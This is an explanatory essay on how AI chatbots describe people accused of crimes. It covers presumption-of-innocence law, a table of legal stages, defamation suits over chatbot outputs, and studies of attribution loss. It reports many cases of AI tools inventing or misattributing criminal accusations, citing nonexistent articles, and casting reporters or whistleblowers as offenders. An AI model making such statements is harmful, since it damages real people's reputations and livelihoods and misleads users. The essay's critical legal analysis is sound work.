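# How AI models should describe people accused of crimes

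## What the presumption of innocence requires, and of whom

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions about named people, some of whom are accused of crimes. Suppose a user writes that prosecutors charged a fictional man, Daniel Marsh, with arson last month, and asks whether he did it. The charge means that prosecutors think they can prove their case, but no court has heard it yet. If the chatbot answers "yes", it may contribute to Marsh losing his job over something he did not do. If it refuses to discuss him, it withholds a public fact that his neighbours have good reason to want. If it dismisses the accusation, it wrongs the people whose house burned down.

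The presumption of innocence is the principle that a person accused of a crime counts as innocent until the prosecution has proved guilt according to law. Lawyers use the term for both a rule about how courts decide cases and a rule about what officials may say in public, neither of which was written with chatbots in mind.

### A rule for trials and a rule for officials

At a trial, the presumption of innocence requires the prosecution to prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt, according to *General Comment No. 32* (2007), the UN Human Rights Committee's guidance on fair trials. Marsh does not have to show where he was on the night of the fire. If the jurors think he probably set it but still have a reasonable doubt, they must acquit him.

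The main human rights texts state the principle in nearly identical words. Article 11 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) grants it to everyone charged with a penal offence and requires proof of guilt in a public trial, with the guarantees a defence needs. Article 14(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN committee monitors, made it binding on the states that joined. Under Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights, anyone charged with an offence is "presumed innocent until proved guilty according to law". None of these provisions mentions press conferences or public statements.

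Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/343* (2016) requires member states to ensure that public authorities do not refer to a suspect or an accused person as guilty, in public statements or in court decisions on other matters, before guilt has been proved. The protection starts when the authorities first suspect someone, even if that person does not know it, and lasts until the decision on guilt is final. The directive still allows prosecutors to file an indictment that asserts guilt, judges to order detention because of incriminating evidence, and police to release a video and ask the public to help identify the person in it.

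The Directive largely codifies earlier rulings of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, as Cras and Erbežnik note in *The Directive on the Presumption of Innocence*. The most important of these for public speech came in a French case. In December 1976 someone murdered Jean de Broglie, a member of parliament, in front of the building where Patrick Allenet de Ribemont lived. Police arrested Allenet de Ribemont five days later. The same day, the interior minister and two senior police officers discussed the case at a press conference, which two television channels reported. The minister announced that "the haul is complete", and one of the officers named Allenet de Ribemont as an instigator of the murder. Prosecutors had not yet charged him. He spent about six weeks in custody on a charge of aiding and abetting, and in 1980 the investigating judge decided there was no case to answer.

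The European Court of Human Rights held in *Allenet de Ribemont v. France* (1995) that public authorities other than courts can infringe the presumption of innocence. Senior officers had called Allenet de Ribemont an instigator of murder "without any qualification or reservation", which the Court found encouraged the public to believe him guilty and prejudged the question for the courts. His arrest was enough to make him a person "charged" in the Convention's sense. The Court rejected the French government's arguments that only a court could breach the presumption, and that the remarks did no legal damage because they bound no judge and later inquiries could prove them wrong. It accepted that officials may inform the public about an investigation, provided they do so with discretion and circumspection. Judge Mifsud Bonnici, dissenting, pointed out that the Court had never before extended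 the rule beyond judges and courts.

The presumption of innocence also binds officials after a criminal case ends. In *Allen v. the United Kingdom* (2013), which concerned a woman whose conviction an appeal court had quashed, the European Court of Human Rights reasoned that people who are acquitted or whose prosecutions are abandoned remain innocent in the eyes of the law, and that officials must treat them accordingly. For a long time, the court let officials voice suspicion about someone whose case was dropped without a ruling on the merits, but was stricter after an acquittal. It gave up that distinction in *Nealon and Hallam v. the United Kingdom* (2024). In both situations, the test is now whether the authority's decision or reasoning imputes criminal liability to the person.

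That protection is narrow. Victor Nealon had served more than seventeen years for attempted rape, and Sam Hallam more than seven for murder, before the Court of Appeal quashed their convictions on new evidence. Both applied for compensation, which a British statute allows only where a new fact shows beyond reasonable doubt that the person did not commit the offence. The justice secretary refused both applications, but wrote in each letter that the man remained innocent of the charges. The two men argued at the European Court of Human Rights that the test made them prove their innocence. They lost by 12 votes to 5, according to the court's press release, *Rejection of claims for compensation for miscarriage of justice* (2024). The majority reasoned that refusing compensation on these terms did not impute guilt. The five dissenters called the test "virtually insurmountable", and JUSTICE, a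 British law reform charity, reports in its *Statement on Sam Hallam & Victor Nealon* that more than 93% of applicants fail it. So officials may not treat a cleared person as guilty, but Article 6(2) does not oblige them to declare that he did not commit the crime or to pay him for the years he spent in prison.

### Why the rule mostly stops short of private speakers

All of these instruments place their duties on states. The European Union's rules on public statements cover those made by police, judges, ministers and other public officials, and leave the freedom of the press to national law. The UN Human Rights Committee similarly gives public authorities a duty not to prejudge a trial, but says only that the media "should avoid" coverage that undermines the presumption. Even a police officer's accusation may fall outside the rule if he makes it in his own book. An officer who had worked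 on the disappearance of Madeleine McCann later wrote a book accusing her parents of involvement, and they sued him. Ruling on their complaint in 2022, the European Court of Human Rights doubted that this civil claim was linked closely enough to the criminal investigation for Article 6(2) to apply, as it recalled in Nealon and Hallam's case.

A newspaper that calls Marsh an arsonist before his trial therefore does not breach the Convention, and neither does a company whose chatbot does the same. But Article 9-1 of the French Civil Code, which applies to private publishers, lets a judge order a correction when someone publicly presents a person under investigation as guilty before conviction. A police force or justice ministry could breach the Convention if a chatbot on its own website called him an arsonist, since the chatbot's answers would plausibly count as the authority's own statements.

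Other rules apply more directly to private speakers. Defamation law gives people a remedy against false statements that damage their reputations. Contempt of court covers publications that risk prejudicing a live trial. Privacy law in some countries protects a suspect's identity before any charge, and data protection law requires those who handle personal data to keep it accurate. Codes of press ethics bind journalists whose publishers have signed up to them. These rules protect different things, so together they do not create a version of Article 6(2) for private speakers. For example, an accurate article about a defendant's earlier convictions will rarely be defamatory, but in England it can be a serious contempt if it appears during the trial.

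Free speech is one reason states have not required everyone to observe the presumption of innocence. *Innocent Until Proven Guilty* (2022), a report by Fair Trials, which campaigns for defendants' rights, describes violations as common and blames public appetite for crime stories, but accepts that the presumption has to be weighed against open justice and free expression. Journalists sometimes name wrongdoers whom prosecutors have ignored, and a law that barred anyone from suggesting guilt before a verdict would stop them.

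### Whether private people owe one another the presumption anyway

In *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?*, the philosopher Antony Duff (2013) argued that there are many presumptions of innocence, which differ in who owes them, to whom, and what defeats them. A juror must presume a defendant innocent until guilt is proved. A prosecutor owes a weaker presumption, which bars her from putting anyone on trial without enough evidence to make a case to answer. Both rest on what Duff calls civic trust, a modest readiness to treat fellow citizens as law-abiding until their own conduct gives reason not to. People show it when they walk past strangers instead of crossing the road to avoid them.

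Duff's civic presumption governs conduct, not belief. Someone who privately thinks Marsh is guilty doesn't infringe it by ending their friendship or refusing to do business with him. Painting accusations on his house or shutting him out of public places does infringe it. A chatbot that tells anyone who asks that Marsh set the fire seems closer to the graffiti than to the ended friendship, because it spreads the accusation among people who have no dealings with him. The comparison is imperfect because each answer goes to one user who chose to ask.

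Critics of this view would apply the presumption only within the criminal process. They argue that it exists to restrain the state's powers to search a suspect's home, lock him up before trial and punish him afterwards. Private citizens lack these powers, so on this account they do not need the same restraint, and a person they slander can sue. Another worry is that the presumption weakens when applied outside that process. Magnus Ulväng objected that a genuine principle needs institutional support, which a presumption lacks if no law recognises it.

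In *Presumptions Broad and Narrow* (2013), his reply to Ulväng and four other critics, Duff conceded a good deal. He wrote that the civic presumption belongs to political morality and that he had never meant to make civic trust a legal duty. He saw the use of the word "presumption" outside the criminal process as a matter of presentation, and suspected that "nothing of real substance hangs on it". He still maintained that citizens owe one another civic trust, and that it would be strange if the courtroom rule had no connection with how people treat each other elsewhere.

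A developer can decide what its chatbot should tell people about Marsh without settling this. The chatbot has usually seen reports of an accusation but not the evidence a jury will hear, so accuracy alone rules out telling a user that he did it. The two views give different answers in harder cases, where the public evidence looks overwhelming before trial, or where a jury has acquitted and many informed people think it was wrong. In those cases, a critic of Duff could let a private speaker argue for guilt, within the law of defamation. On Duff's view, a public accusation would need more justification than the speaker's own confidence. The developer's written rules are the place to settle whether a chatbot should ever disagree with a verdict.

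### The legal stages of a case

Much of the practical work is knowing what stage a case has reached. The names and order of the stages vary by country, but the following terms cover most of them.

| Legal stage | What has happened | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour | People say or hint that someone committed a crime, and no authority has acted. | Everything, including whether there was a crime. |
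| Investigation | Police or another agency are looking into a possible crime. | Whether a person connected with it is a suspect, a witness or a victim. |
| Arrest | Police have detained someone on suspicion. | Whether prosecutors will bring a charge. |
| Charge | Prosecutors have formally accused someone of a specific offence. | Whether the evidence will stand up in court. |
| Trial | A court is hearing the evidence. | The verdict. What lawyers and witnesses allege in court is still a claim. |
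| Conviction | A court has found guilt proved or accepted a guilty plea. | Whether an appeal will succeed. |
| Acquittal | A court has found that the prosecution did not prove guilt. | Whether the person did the act. |
| Charges dropped | Prosecutors or a judge have ended the case without a verdict. | Whether the person did the act, and often why the case ended. |
| Conviction overturned | A higher court has set the conviction aside. | Whether a retrial will follow and, usually, whether the person did the act. |

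A charge carries more weight than a rumour. In England prosecutors may proceed only when they see "a realistic prospect of conviction", and Duff accepts that a charge on such evidence qualifies the presumption, because nobody could justify putting a man on trial while treating him in every way as innocent. The charge still does not defeat the presumption. Other events between arrest and verdict are weaker evidence of guilt than they appear. The UN Human Rights Committee warns against treating the length of someone's detention before trial as a sign of guilt, and neither a refusal of bail nor a finding of liability in a civil case affects the presumption.

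The European Convention on Human Rights uses "charged" in a wide sense to protect suspects early. Allenet de Ribemont counted as charged from the day of his arrest, although French prosecutors did not charge him for another two weeks. A chatbot that called an arrested man "charged" before prosecutors had charged him would overstate the case against him.

Once someone has been convicted, a speaker may say that they committed the crime, although the presumption of innocence can continue after conviction. Lawyers in common-law countries usually treat the verdict as the end of the presumption. Under the EU's rules it lasts until the decision is definitive, so in many European countries a person with a pending appeal is still presumed innocent.

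Acquittal causes the most confusion. It means that the prosecution failed to prove its case to the criminal standard, which can happen when the defendant had nothing to do with the crime and also when he probably committed it. British judges have insisted on this in a long disagreement with the European Court of Human Rights. In *A Constitutional Clash Averted* (2024), Graham describes them as very hostile to that court's earlier judgments on the presumption. Lord Mance, in the UK Supreme Court's ruling on Nealon and Hallam, observed that a civil court may find facts proved on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) when a criminal court could not find the same facts proved beyond reasonable doubt. In his view, the civil judge oversteps only by suggesting that the criminal case should have ended differently.

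The philosopher Larry Laudan drew a more radical conclusion from the same fact. He argued that if "not guilty" covers both the innocent and the probably guilty, the verdict is "neither very informative nor very exculpatory", and he proposed four verdicts instead: guilty, probably guilty, probably innocent and innocent. Duff answered that we learn what we need to know from an acquittal, which is that nobody has defeated the presumption of innocence. A verdict of "probably guilty" would also create a permanent class of suspects, when the roles of suspect and defendant are supposed to be temporary. Laudan is right about what an acquittal proves, but Duff has the stronger argument about how to treat the person afterwards, because otherwise someone whom the state tried and failed to convict could never shed the accusation.

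An overturned conviction needs the same caution. The Court of Appeal quashed Nealon's conviction after tests found an unknown man's DNA on the victim's clothes. It said that the new evidence substantially affected the safety of the conviction but had not "demolished" the prosecution's case. Hallam asked the court to state that he was innocent, and it declined. Neither decision is a finding of guilt, and describing either man as "cleared on a technicality" would be false and cruel. Dropped charges can be even harder to interpret. Prosecutors abandon cases because the evidence is weak, but also because a time limit has run out or a further trial would serve no public purpose.

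### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

The underlying AI model can get the information it needs to place Marsh at the right stage in three ways. It may rely on its training data, the large body of text used to train it before its release. That text stops at a certain date, and a jury may have acquitted Marsh since. It may search the web while composing its answer, which can turn up yesterday's verdict but can just as easily turn up a two-year-old report of the arrest, or a page about another Daniel Marsh. Or the user may paste in a news story, a police statement or a neighbour's post and ask for a summary. The model may then have no information about the matter beyond what the user chose to include. Many answers mix these sources, and the user often cannot tell from the wording which source a given sentence is based on.

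## False accusations by chatbots and how courts have treated them

Since 2023, people have discovered AI products falsely describing them as embezzlers, murderers or sex offenders. Some asked the developer for a correction, and some sued. Sorting the cases by type of error helps explain them, because a model can make a mistake when it draws on its training data, gathers web pages, or summarizes those pages.

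### The kinds of error

An invented accusation is a criminal allegation that appears in a model's output but in no source. In 2023 Eugene Volokh, an American law professor who writes about AI and libel, asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment by law professors, with quotations from newspapers. In one example, Jonathan Turley, a professor at George Washington University, harassed a student on a class trip to Alaska. ChatGPT cited a 2018 Washington Post article that did not exist, and Turley had never taken students to Alaska. The form of the request probably contributed, because a language model predicts likely text and such examples usually include a name, a place, a date and a newspaper. The model could supply all of these without a real case. Microsoft's Bing chatbot later repeated the accusation and cited an article Turley had written to complain about it.

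ChatGPT did much the same to Mark Walters, an American radio host who comments on gun rights. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked it to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights organisation. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters was not a party to the real lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* points out that Walters was a spokesman for the foundation, which may explain how his name got into the answer.

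The longest list of allegedly invented accusations comes from Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist. He is suing Google over 22 statements that he says its AI tools generated between August and October 2025, which Judge Adams (2026) summarises in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Starbuck alleges that the tools falsely described him as having been accused of sexual assault by several women, having a 2001 conviction for assault, and having shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. He says the tools also made up an ex-wife and the sources they cited. Google does not argue that any of the statements is true. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot's claim that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

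In a role error, a chatbot describes a witness, victim, reporter or whistleblower as the offender. Brian Hood, the mayor of an Australian shire, once worked for a banknote-printing subsidiary of the country's central bank and helped expose bribes the subsidiary was paying to win foreign contracts. In 2023 he learned that ChatGPT was saying he was guilty of taking part in the bribery and had been sentenced to prison. Prosecutors had never charged him. His lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice demanding a correction, but he did not sue.

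Martin Bernklau had spent years reporting on trials for newspapers in southern Germany. When he entered his own name into Microsoft's Copilot in 2024, it described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman, the sort of people whose trials he had covered. It also gave out his address. Much of the online text about Bernklau and Hood places their names close to descriptions of crimes. A model can learn to associate a name with a crime without learning what the person did, and a man named in a story about child abuse is more often the defendant than the reporter.

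An identity error attaches one person's criminal record to another, usually someone with the same or a similar name. According to the American law firm Haynes Boone, the technologist Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in 2023 after a Bing answer merged him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, and attributed an eighteen-year prison sentence to him. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert in December 2025 because the organisers had seen a Google AI Overview (an AI-written summary above the search results) stating that he had convictions for sex offences. The information apparently came from articles about another man with the same surname.

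Identity errors can also affect companies. In January 2026 a search for a Munich publisher's name together with *Betrugsmasche*, the German for a fraud scheme, produced an AI Overview that presented the publisher as known for disreputable practices. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation, a first* (2026) describes an affirmative opening line, a section on the characteristics of the alleged scheme, and a section of advice headed "what you can do". The overview linked the publisher and one of its subsidiaries to other firms with which they said they had no connection. Munich Regional Court I (2026) recorded as undisputed that Google's autocomplete suggested the search to people who typed in the company's name. Users could therefore find the overview without already suspecting the publisher.

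The case of James Keene combines a role error with an identity error. Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, entered a prison in the 1990s to win the confidence of Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. The television series *Black Bird* later dramatised the story. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports Keene's allegation that in May 2025 AI Overviews stated that he was serving life without parole. The overviews allegedly first attributed this to Wikipedia and later said the sentence was for the murders of three women. Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. An overview in June 2026 allegedly placed him in a prison in Butner, North Carolina, where Hall is serving a life sentence for kidnapping. If Keene's account is right, the model drew on a page about both men and attributed Hall's sentence to Keene, the informant.

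AI can also produce a false report from an accurate source. In December 2024, Apple's AI feature for summarizing phone notifications condensed several BBC News alerts into one line that included "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom prosecutors had just charged with murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, was alive and in custody, as the BBC had reported, but the false summary appeared under the BBC's name. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended the summaries for news apps the following month. The error probably came from compressing a headline about a shooting and a suspect's name into a few words, which left little room to say who shot whom. A reader could easily have taken the reported suicide as an admission of guilt, even though the line accused Mangione of no crime.

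All these cases became known because the error was dramatic and someone noticed it. People tend to learn what a chatbot says about them by searching for their own names or by losing a booking. If a chatbot told an employer that Daniel Marsh had a conviction for arson, when prosecutors had only charged him, the employer might choose another applicant, and Marsh would never find out why. The lawsuits therefore don't show how often models make less dramatic mistakes.

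### What someone has to prove in court

Defamation law varies by country and, in the United States, by state. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a guide by the American law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists four things a claimant must establish: that the defendant published a statement to someone other than the claimant, that it was a false statement of fact about the claimant, that the defendant was at fault to the degree the law requires, and that the statement harmed the claimant's reputation. Showing only that an AI model made something up does not meet these requirements.

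Few of the suits have reached a ruling on these points, and no court has awarded damages in any of those below.

| Suit | What the AI output allegedly stated | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | He stood accused of embezzlement. | The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. |
| Battle v. Microsoft, Maryland | He had another man's conviction. | The court sent the dispute to arbitration. |
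| Starbuck v. Meta, Delaware | He took part in the Capitol riot. | The parties settled in August 2025. |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | The state's attorney general was suing the company. | In autumn 2025 the parties were still disputing whether it belonged in state or federal court. |
| Publishers v. Google, Munich | They ran or were known for fraud schemes. | The court granted a preliminary injunction in May 2026, and Google said it would appeal. |
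| MacIsaac v. Google, Canada | He was a convicted sex offender. | He discontinued the suit in July 2026. |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | He had committed sexual assault and other crimes. | The court refused to dismiss it in July 2026. |
| Keene v. Google, Illinois | He was serving life for murder. | A judge let part of it proceed in September 2026, and Keene amended his complaint in October. |

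MacIsaac's withdrawal and Starbuck's settlement with Meta resolved no legal questions. The two American rulings from 2026 only allowed the claims to go forward. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so neither ruling found that Google defamed anyone.

### Disclaimers and statements of fact

Walters is the only American claimant in the table whose case a court has decided on the evidence. Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when one side could not win on the evidence gathered. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that, for a statement to be defamatory under Georgia law, a reader must reasonably be able to understand it as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff". The judge held that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably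 have understood the words that way.

She relied on the circumstances of the conversation as well as general warnings. OpenAI had warned in its terms of use that ChatGPT could be inaccurate. ChatGPT's replies to Riehl had also included warnings that it could not access the document he had linked to and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT produced what he called "flat-out fictional responses", and he had the real complaint to compare with the summary. He doubted the accusation from the start and confirmed within about ninety minutes that it was false.

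Google has tried to extend this argument to ordinary searchers. In January 2026 it told a federal judge in Illinois that disclaimers stop users from believing that AI Overviews convey facts, the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). In Keene's case, it pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes" and described the overviews as a starting point for research. Judge Thomas Durkin did not accept this as a reason to dismiss the whole case. According to Bot Mutiny, a website that follows AI lawsuits, he found in September 2026 that the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared, a factual question to be resolved later.

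Judge Adams took a similar view in Starbuck's case. Google asked her to take notice of its disclaimers, but she had no evidence of what they stated, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck saw them. She distinguished Walters's suit because the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. She added that Delaware law does not require proof that the reader believed the accusation, only that a reader would understand it to be defamatory. Riehl's scepticism, which counted heavily against Walters, would therefore have mattered less in Delaware.

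The Munich court rejected outright Google's disclaimer argument that users know AI-generated text can be wrong and can check the linked sources. The judges applied the German press law concept of the *Titelseitenleser*, a reader who sees only the front page. A newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, and by the same logic, a searcher who reads a confident, self-contained summary has no reason to open every link. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the court also observed that Google undercut its own product by portraying it as largely untrustworthy.

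Courts can reasonably give disclaimers some weight. Chatbots make mistakes, so a warning that they do is accurate. If warnings never counted, a developer might face a claim for every error in a private conversation, even one the user recognised at once. Inforrm, a British media law blog, accepts the result in Walters's case on its facts but questions how long the reasoning will hold. As people come to trust AI systems and use them at work, it becomes harder to argue that a reasonable user would not take their answers as fact.

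That doubt seems right to me only for general warnings, and they are the kind that developers attach to everything.

A label that appears under both true and false answers does not help readers tell them apart. ChatGPT's warning that it could not open Riehl's document was far more useful because it was about the answer he was reading. Developers would better protect people such as Marsh by having models leave out accusations for which they have found no source, or at least by including a note in the answer that no source was found.

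### Whose statement it is, and who received it

For decades, search engines and social networks have avoided most liability for what other people write. In the United States, a 1996 statute called Section 230 shields online services from claims over content that someone else supplied. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, argue that the statute does not protect text that a company's own AI generates. Google did not rely on the statute in its motion against Starbuck. It assumed, for that motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Judge Adams did not have to decide the point.

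The Munich court ruled that an AI Overview is Google's own content. Google had argued that it merely displayed other people's information automatically, and that it could be liable only after someone had alerted it to an obvious violation. But an overview draws material from several pages, arranges it under new headings and answers the question directly, using algorithms that only Google controls. Some of the claims about the publishers, including their supposed links to other firms, appeared in none of the pages that the overview cited. The publishers therefore had no website to sue over those claims, and nobody would be responsible for them if Google were not.

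The judges also refused to give AI summaries the leniency that German courts show to ordinary search engines. That leniency exists because people need search results to find their way around the internet, whereas they can manage without an AI summary. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court had accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false overview, but it rejected a claim by plastic surgeons because the text was not false when read in full.

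The Munich ruling is limited because it is only a preliminary injunction from a court of first instance. Google called the errors "specific and narrow" and said in June 2026 that it planned to appeal. The court did not ban two of the statements that the publishers had challenged, including one that they sold subscriptions in a disreputable way. The claimants were companies, so they relied on a corporate version of the German right of personality. The court noted that EU data protection law did not apply to them because it protects only natural persons. An individual in Germany could invoke that law, as Arve Hjalmar Holmen did in Norway after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered his own children.

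Even when a chatbot's words count as the developer's own, someone other than the claimant must have received them. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot may give each reader a different answer and leave no public record of it. Walters could identify one recipient. Keene names people in his complaint who he says saw the same or similar results. Starbuck alleges that his children and colleagues received false statements, and that two strangers approached him about what they had read.

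Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could not portray the tool as a habitual fabricator and then ask the court to believe it on this point. Judge Adams let the allegation stand because Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether a claim is possible, and she could not rule out that the tool had access to records that would show this. The figure is weak evidence because a chatbot does not normally have access to other users' conversations and might invent a precise number in reply to a leading question. Google's logs would be much better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

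### Harm

Walters admitted that ChatGPT's statement had not harmed him, which was one of three independent reasons he lost. The only person who had read it did not believe it. Inforrm expects a similar claim to be hard to win in England, where the Defamation Act 2013 requires a claimant to show that publication has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation.

Other claimants describe more tangible losses. Wolf River Electric, a solar panel company with 200 employees, says customers stopped doing business with it after seeing the false report of a lawsuit. MacIsaac's concert was cancelled. Starbuck pleaded distress, including fear of an attack on his family, and Judge Adams found this could support a claim under Tennessee law even without proof of damage to his reputation. The publishers in Munich did not need to prove a financial loss because they asked the court to stop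 the statements rather than award them money.

A person who has just been arrested may find it hardest to prove that a chatbot's false statement harmed them. Marsh's neighbours already know that prosecutors have charged him with arson. If a chatbot invents an earlier conviction, he will struggle to show how much of their hostility it caused. The invented conviction could still change the mind of an employer who had been prepared to wait for the trial.

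### Fault, and what changes after a complaint

In the United States, the degree of fault that plaintiffs must prove depends on whether they are public figures. Private individuals generally have to show at least negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Public figures must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, actual malice has little to do with spite. Judge Cason treated Walters as a public figure for this purpose, and according to Bot Mutiny, Judge Durkin did the same with Keene. In Starbuck's case, the parties agreed that he was a public figure.

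These rules assume a publisher with a state of mind, but a language model is not a person whom a court can question about what it knew. Prosecutors in Tübingen declined to pursue Bernklau's criminal complaint, reasoning that no human had written the statements about him. American civil courts look instead at the state of mind of people at the company. In Delaware, a claimant must eventually show by clear and convincing evidence that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with actual malice.

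Walters met neither standard. He offered no testimony, documents or expert report showing that OpenAI had been careless. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could fabricate. The court replied that OpenAI had gone to "great lengths" to reduce fabrication and had warned users about it. It added that even if OpenAI knew ChatGPT sometimes made errors, nobody there had any way of knowing that this particular answer, which called Walters an embezzler, would probably be false.

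A company can learn from a complaint that its chatbot's statements are false. Starbuck says he alerted Google in public posts in December 2023 and February 2024, and in letters that its legal department received on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in his suit date from after the second letter. Volokh suggested on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that continuing to publish after executives and lawyers knew of the falsehoods might be enough for actual malice, if Starbuck could prove it. Google objected that he had not disclosed what the letters contained, that they went to lawyers and not to the engineers responsible, and that he had not explained how it could have fixed the problem. Judge Adams held that none of this justified dismissing the case before the parties had exchanged evidence.

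Keene's amended complaint of October 2026 rests on the same idea. He says he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised privately for an "unknown error". He alleges that false overviews continued until late September 2026, and that Google's failure to take reasonable steps to correct them for seventeen months amounts to actual malice. Google had not answered the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it in mid-October.

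In the Munich case, the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The court held Google directly liable for its own content, so the publishers did not have to show that Google had ignored an obvious violation. The judges added that Google had had the opportunity to act in any case.

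Developers have serious objections to a duty to correct whatever someone complains about. They often cannot tell who is right. Google told the Munich court that it did not know whether the publishers were connected to the other firms, and it submitted online reviews in which customers complained about unfulfilled subscriptions and unjustified payment demands. People who really were convicted of crimes can also complain, and a company that granted every complaint would remove accurate information that the public needs.

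Correcting a chatbot is also technically harder than deleting a web page, because the model writes a new answer each time. Microsoft removed the false answers about Bernklau after a data protection authority became involved, but they returned within days. Developers can block a name altogether, as OpenAI evidently did in 2024, when users found that ChatGPT stopped responding as soon as it had to write "Brian Hood" or "Jonathan Turley". This prevented the false accusations, but it also kept ChatGPT from explaining that Hood was a whistleblower and from discussing anyone else with either name.

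Claimants can answer that only the developer can look inside the system, and that more precise corrections are possible. During the Munich dispute, Google's overviews began to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm of a similar kind. Google attributed the change to machine learning and argued that an injunction was no longer necessary, but the court granted one anyway.

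A duty to investigate is easier to defend than a duty to delete. When someone denies a criminal allegation, the developer can check whether any source supports it. If none does, as with Turley's supposed trip to Alaska, the public loses nothing when the developer removes the allegation. If a reliable source does support it, the developer can keep the statement and correct any detail that goes beyond the source. The developer should also check the model's other statements about the person, because a model that has produced one false accusation against someone may later produce a different one.

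Keene's newer allegations show where such a check becomes difficult. He objects to overviews from 2026 that called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Keene went to prison for a drug offence, but he says that he never sold guns and was never a kingpin. A developer could settle the claim about guns by checking the court record. "Kingpin" is partly a matter of opinion, but a model could avoid the word by stating only the offence for which the court sentenced him.

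## What experiments show about how models report accusations

Researchers have to collect many outputs and check each one to learn how often models misreport accusations. The ideal experiment would give a model reports about people at every legal stage, ask it to describe them, and count how often it called a charged person convicted or a convicted person an "alleged" offender. Some related published experiments check whether claims keep their attribution when a model rewrites an article, some grade chatbots' answers about the news, and some ask models to decide criminal cases.

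### Claims that lose their source

Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, had three small models (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) rewrite 2,000 English-language news articles published between 2014 and 2026. For each article, the researchers requested a summary and a story told by an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a perpetrator, a journalist or a neutral observer. The summaries averaged about 300 words, and the stories were about 200 words long. The models declined 74 of the story requests, which left 1,926 stories. The researchers released the collection as ReTold-2k.

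The same three models then judged the outputs. Each output went to the two models that had not written it, because a model tends to judge its own text leniently. The judges compared the output with the original article and looked for six kinds of distortion. One was attribution loss, which the researchers call "claim laundering", as when a model restates something "police said" as plain fact. The table gives the share of outputs in which a judge found each distortion and did not excuse it, averaged over the three judges.

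| Distortion | What changes | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim laundering | A claim stays, but its source disappears. | 44.9% | 34.0% |
| Selective omission | Important content goes missing beyond what the length requires. | 43.7% | 32.9% |
| Invented addition | The output contains facts or judgements that the article lacks. | 41.7% | 54.6% |
| Vanishing actor | A harmful act loses the person who did it. | 1.4% | 8.3% |
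| Causal fading | A stated cause becomes a mere sequence of events. | 2.4% | 16.9% |
| Role reversal | Perpetrator and victim change places. | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Attribution loss was more common in summaries than in stories, even though summaries are supposed to stay close to the article. This is partly because of how the judges counted. A witness telling a story has little reason to add "according to police", so a judge could excuse a missing attribution as natural for that narrator, unless the omission presented a contested claim as fact. The judges excused about a third of all the distortions they detected in the stories, but none in the summaries, because a summary has no narrator.

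Length probably contributed too. The summaries were 50% longer than the stories, so they had room for more claims that could appear without a source, whereas a story that omits a claim cannot repeat it without its source. Park and colleagues also used a simple program to count attribution phrases. The summaries had 0.65 per hundred words and the stories had 0.28. By that measure the summaries kept more attribution, so the table gives no reason to think that asking for a summary is riskier than asking for a story.

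The 44.9% average is evidence that small models often drop attributions even when given the article. It does not mean that models turned almost half of all criminal accusations into facts, because the articles covered trade and sport as well as crime, any claim with a source counted, and one lost attribution was enough to mark a whole summary. The three judges also differed greatly in strictness, with a standard deviation of 24.5 percentage points around that average.

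Larger models have done the same. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about uploaded documents and cites passages from them. The researchers gave the tools up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the American attempt to ban TikTok, and asked five questions, from very broad to very specific. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT, 40% for Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM.

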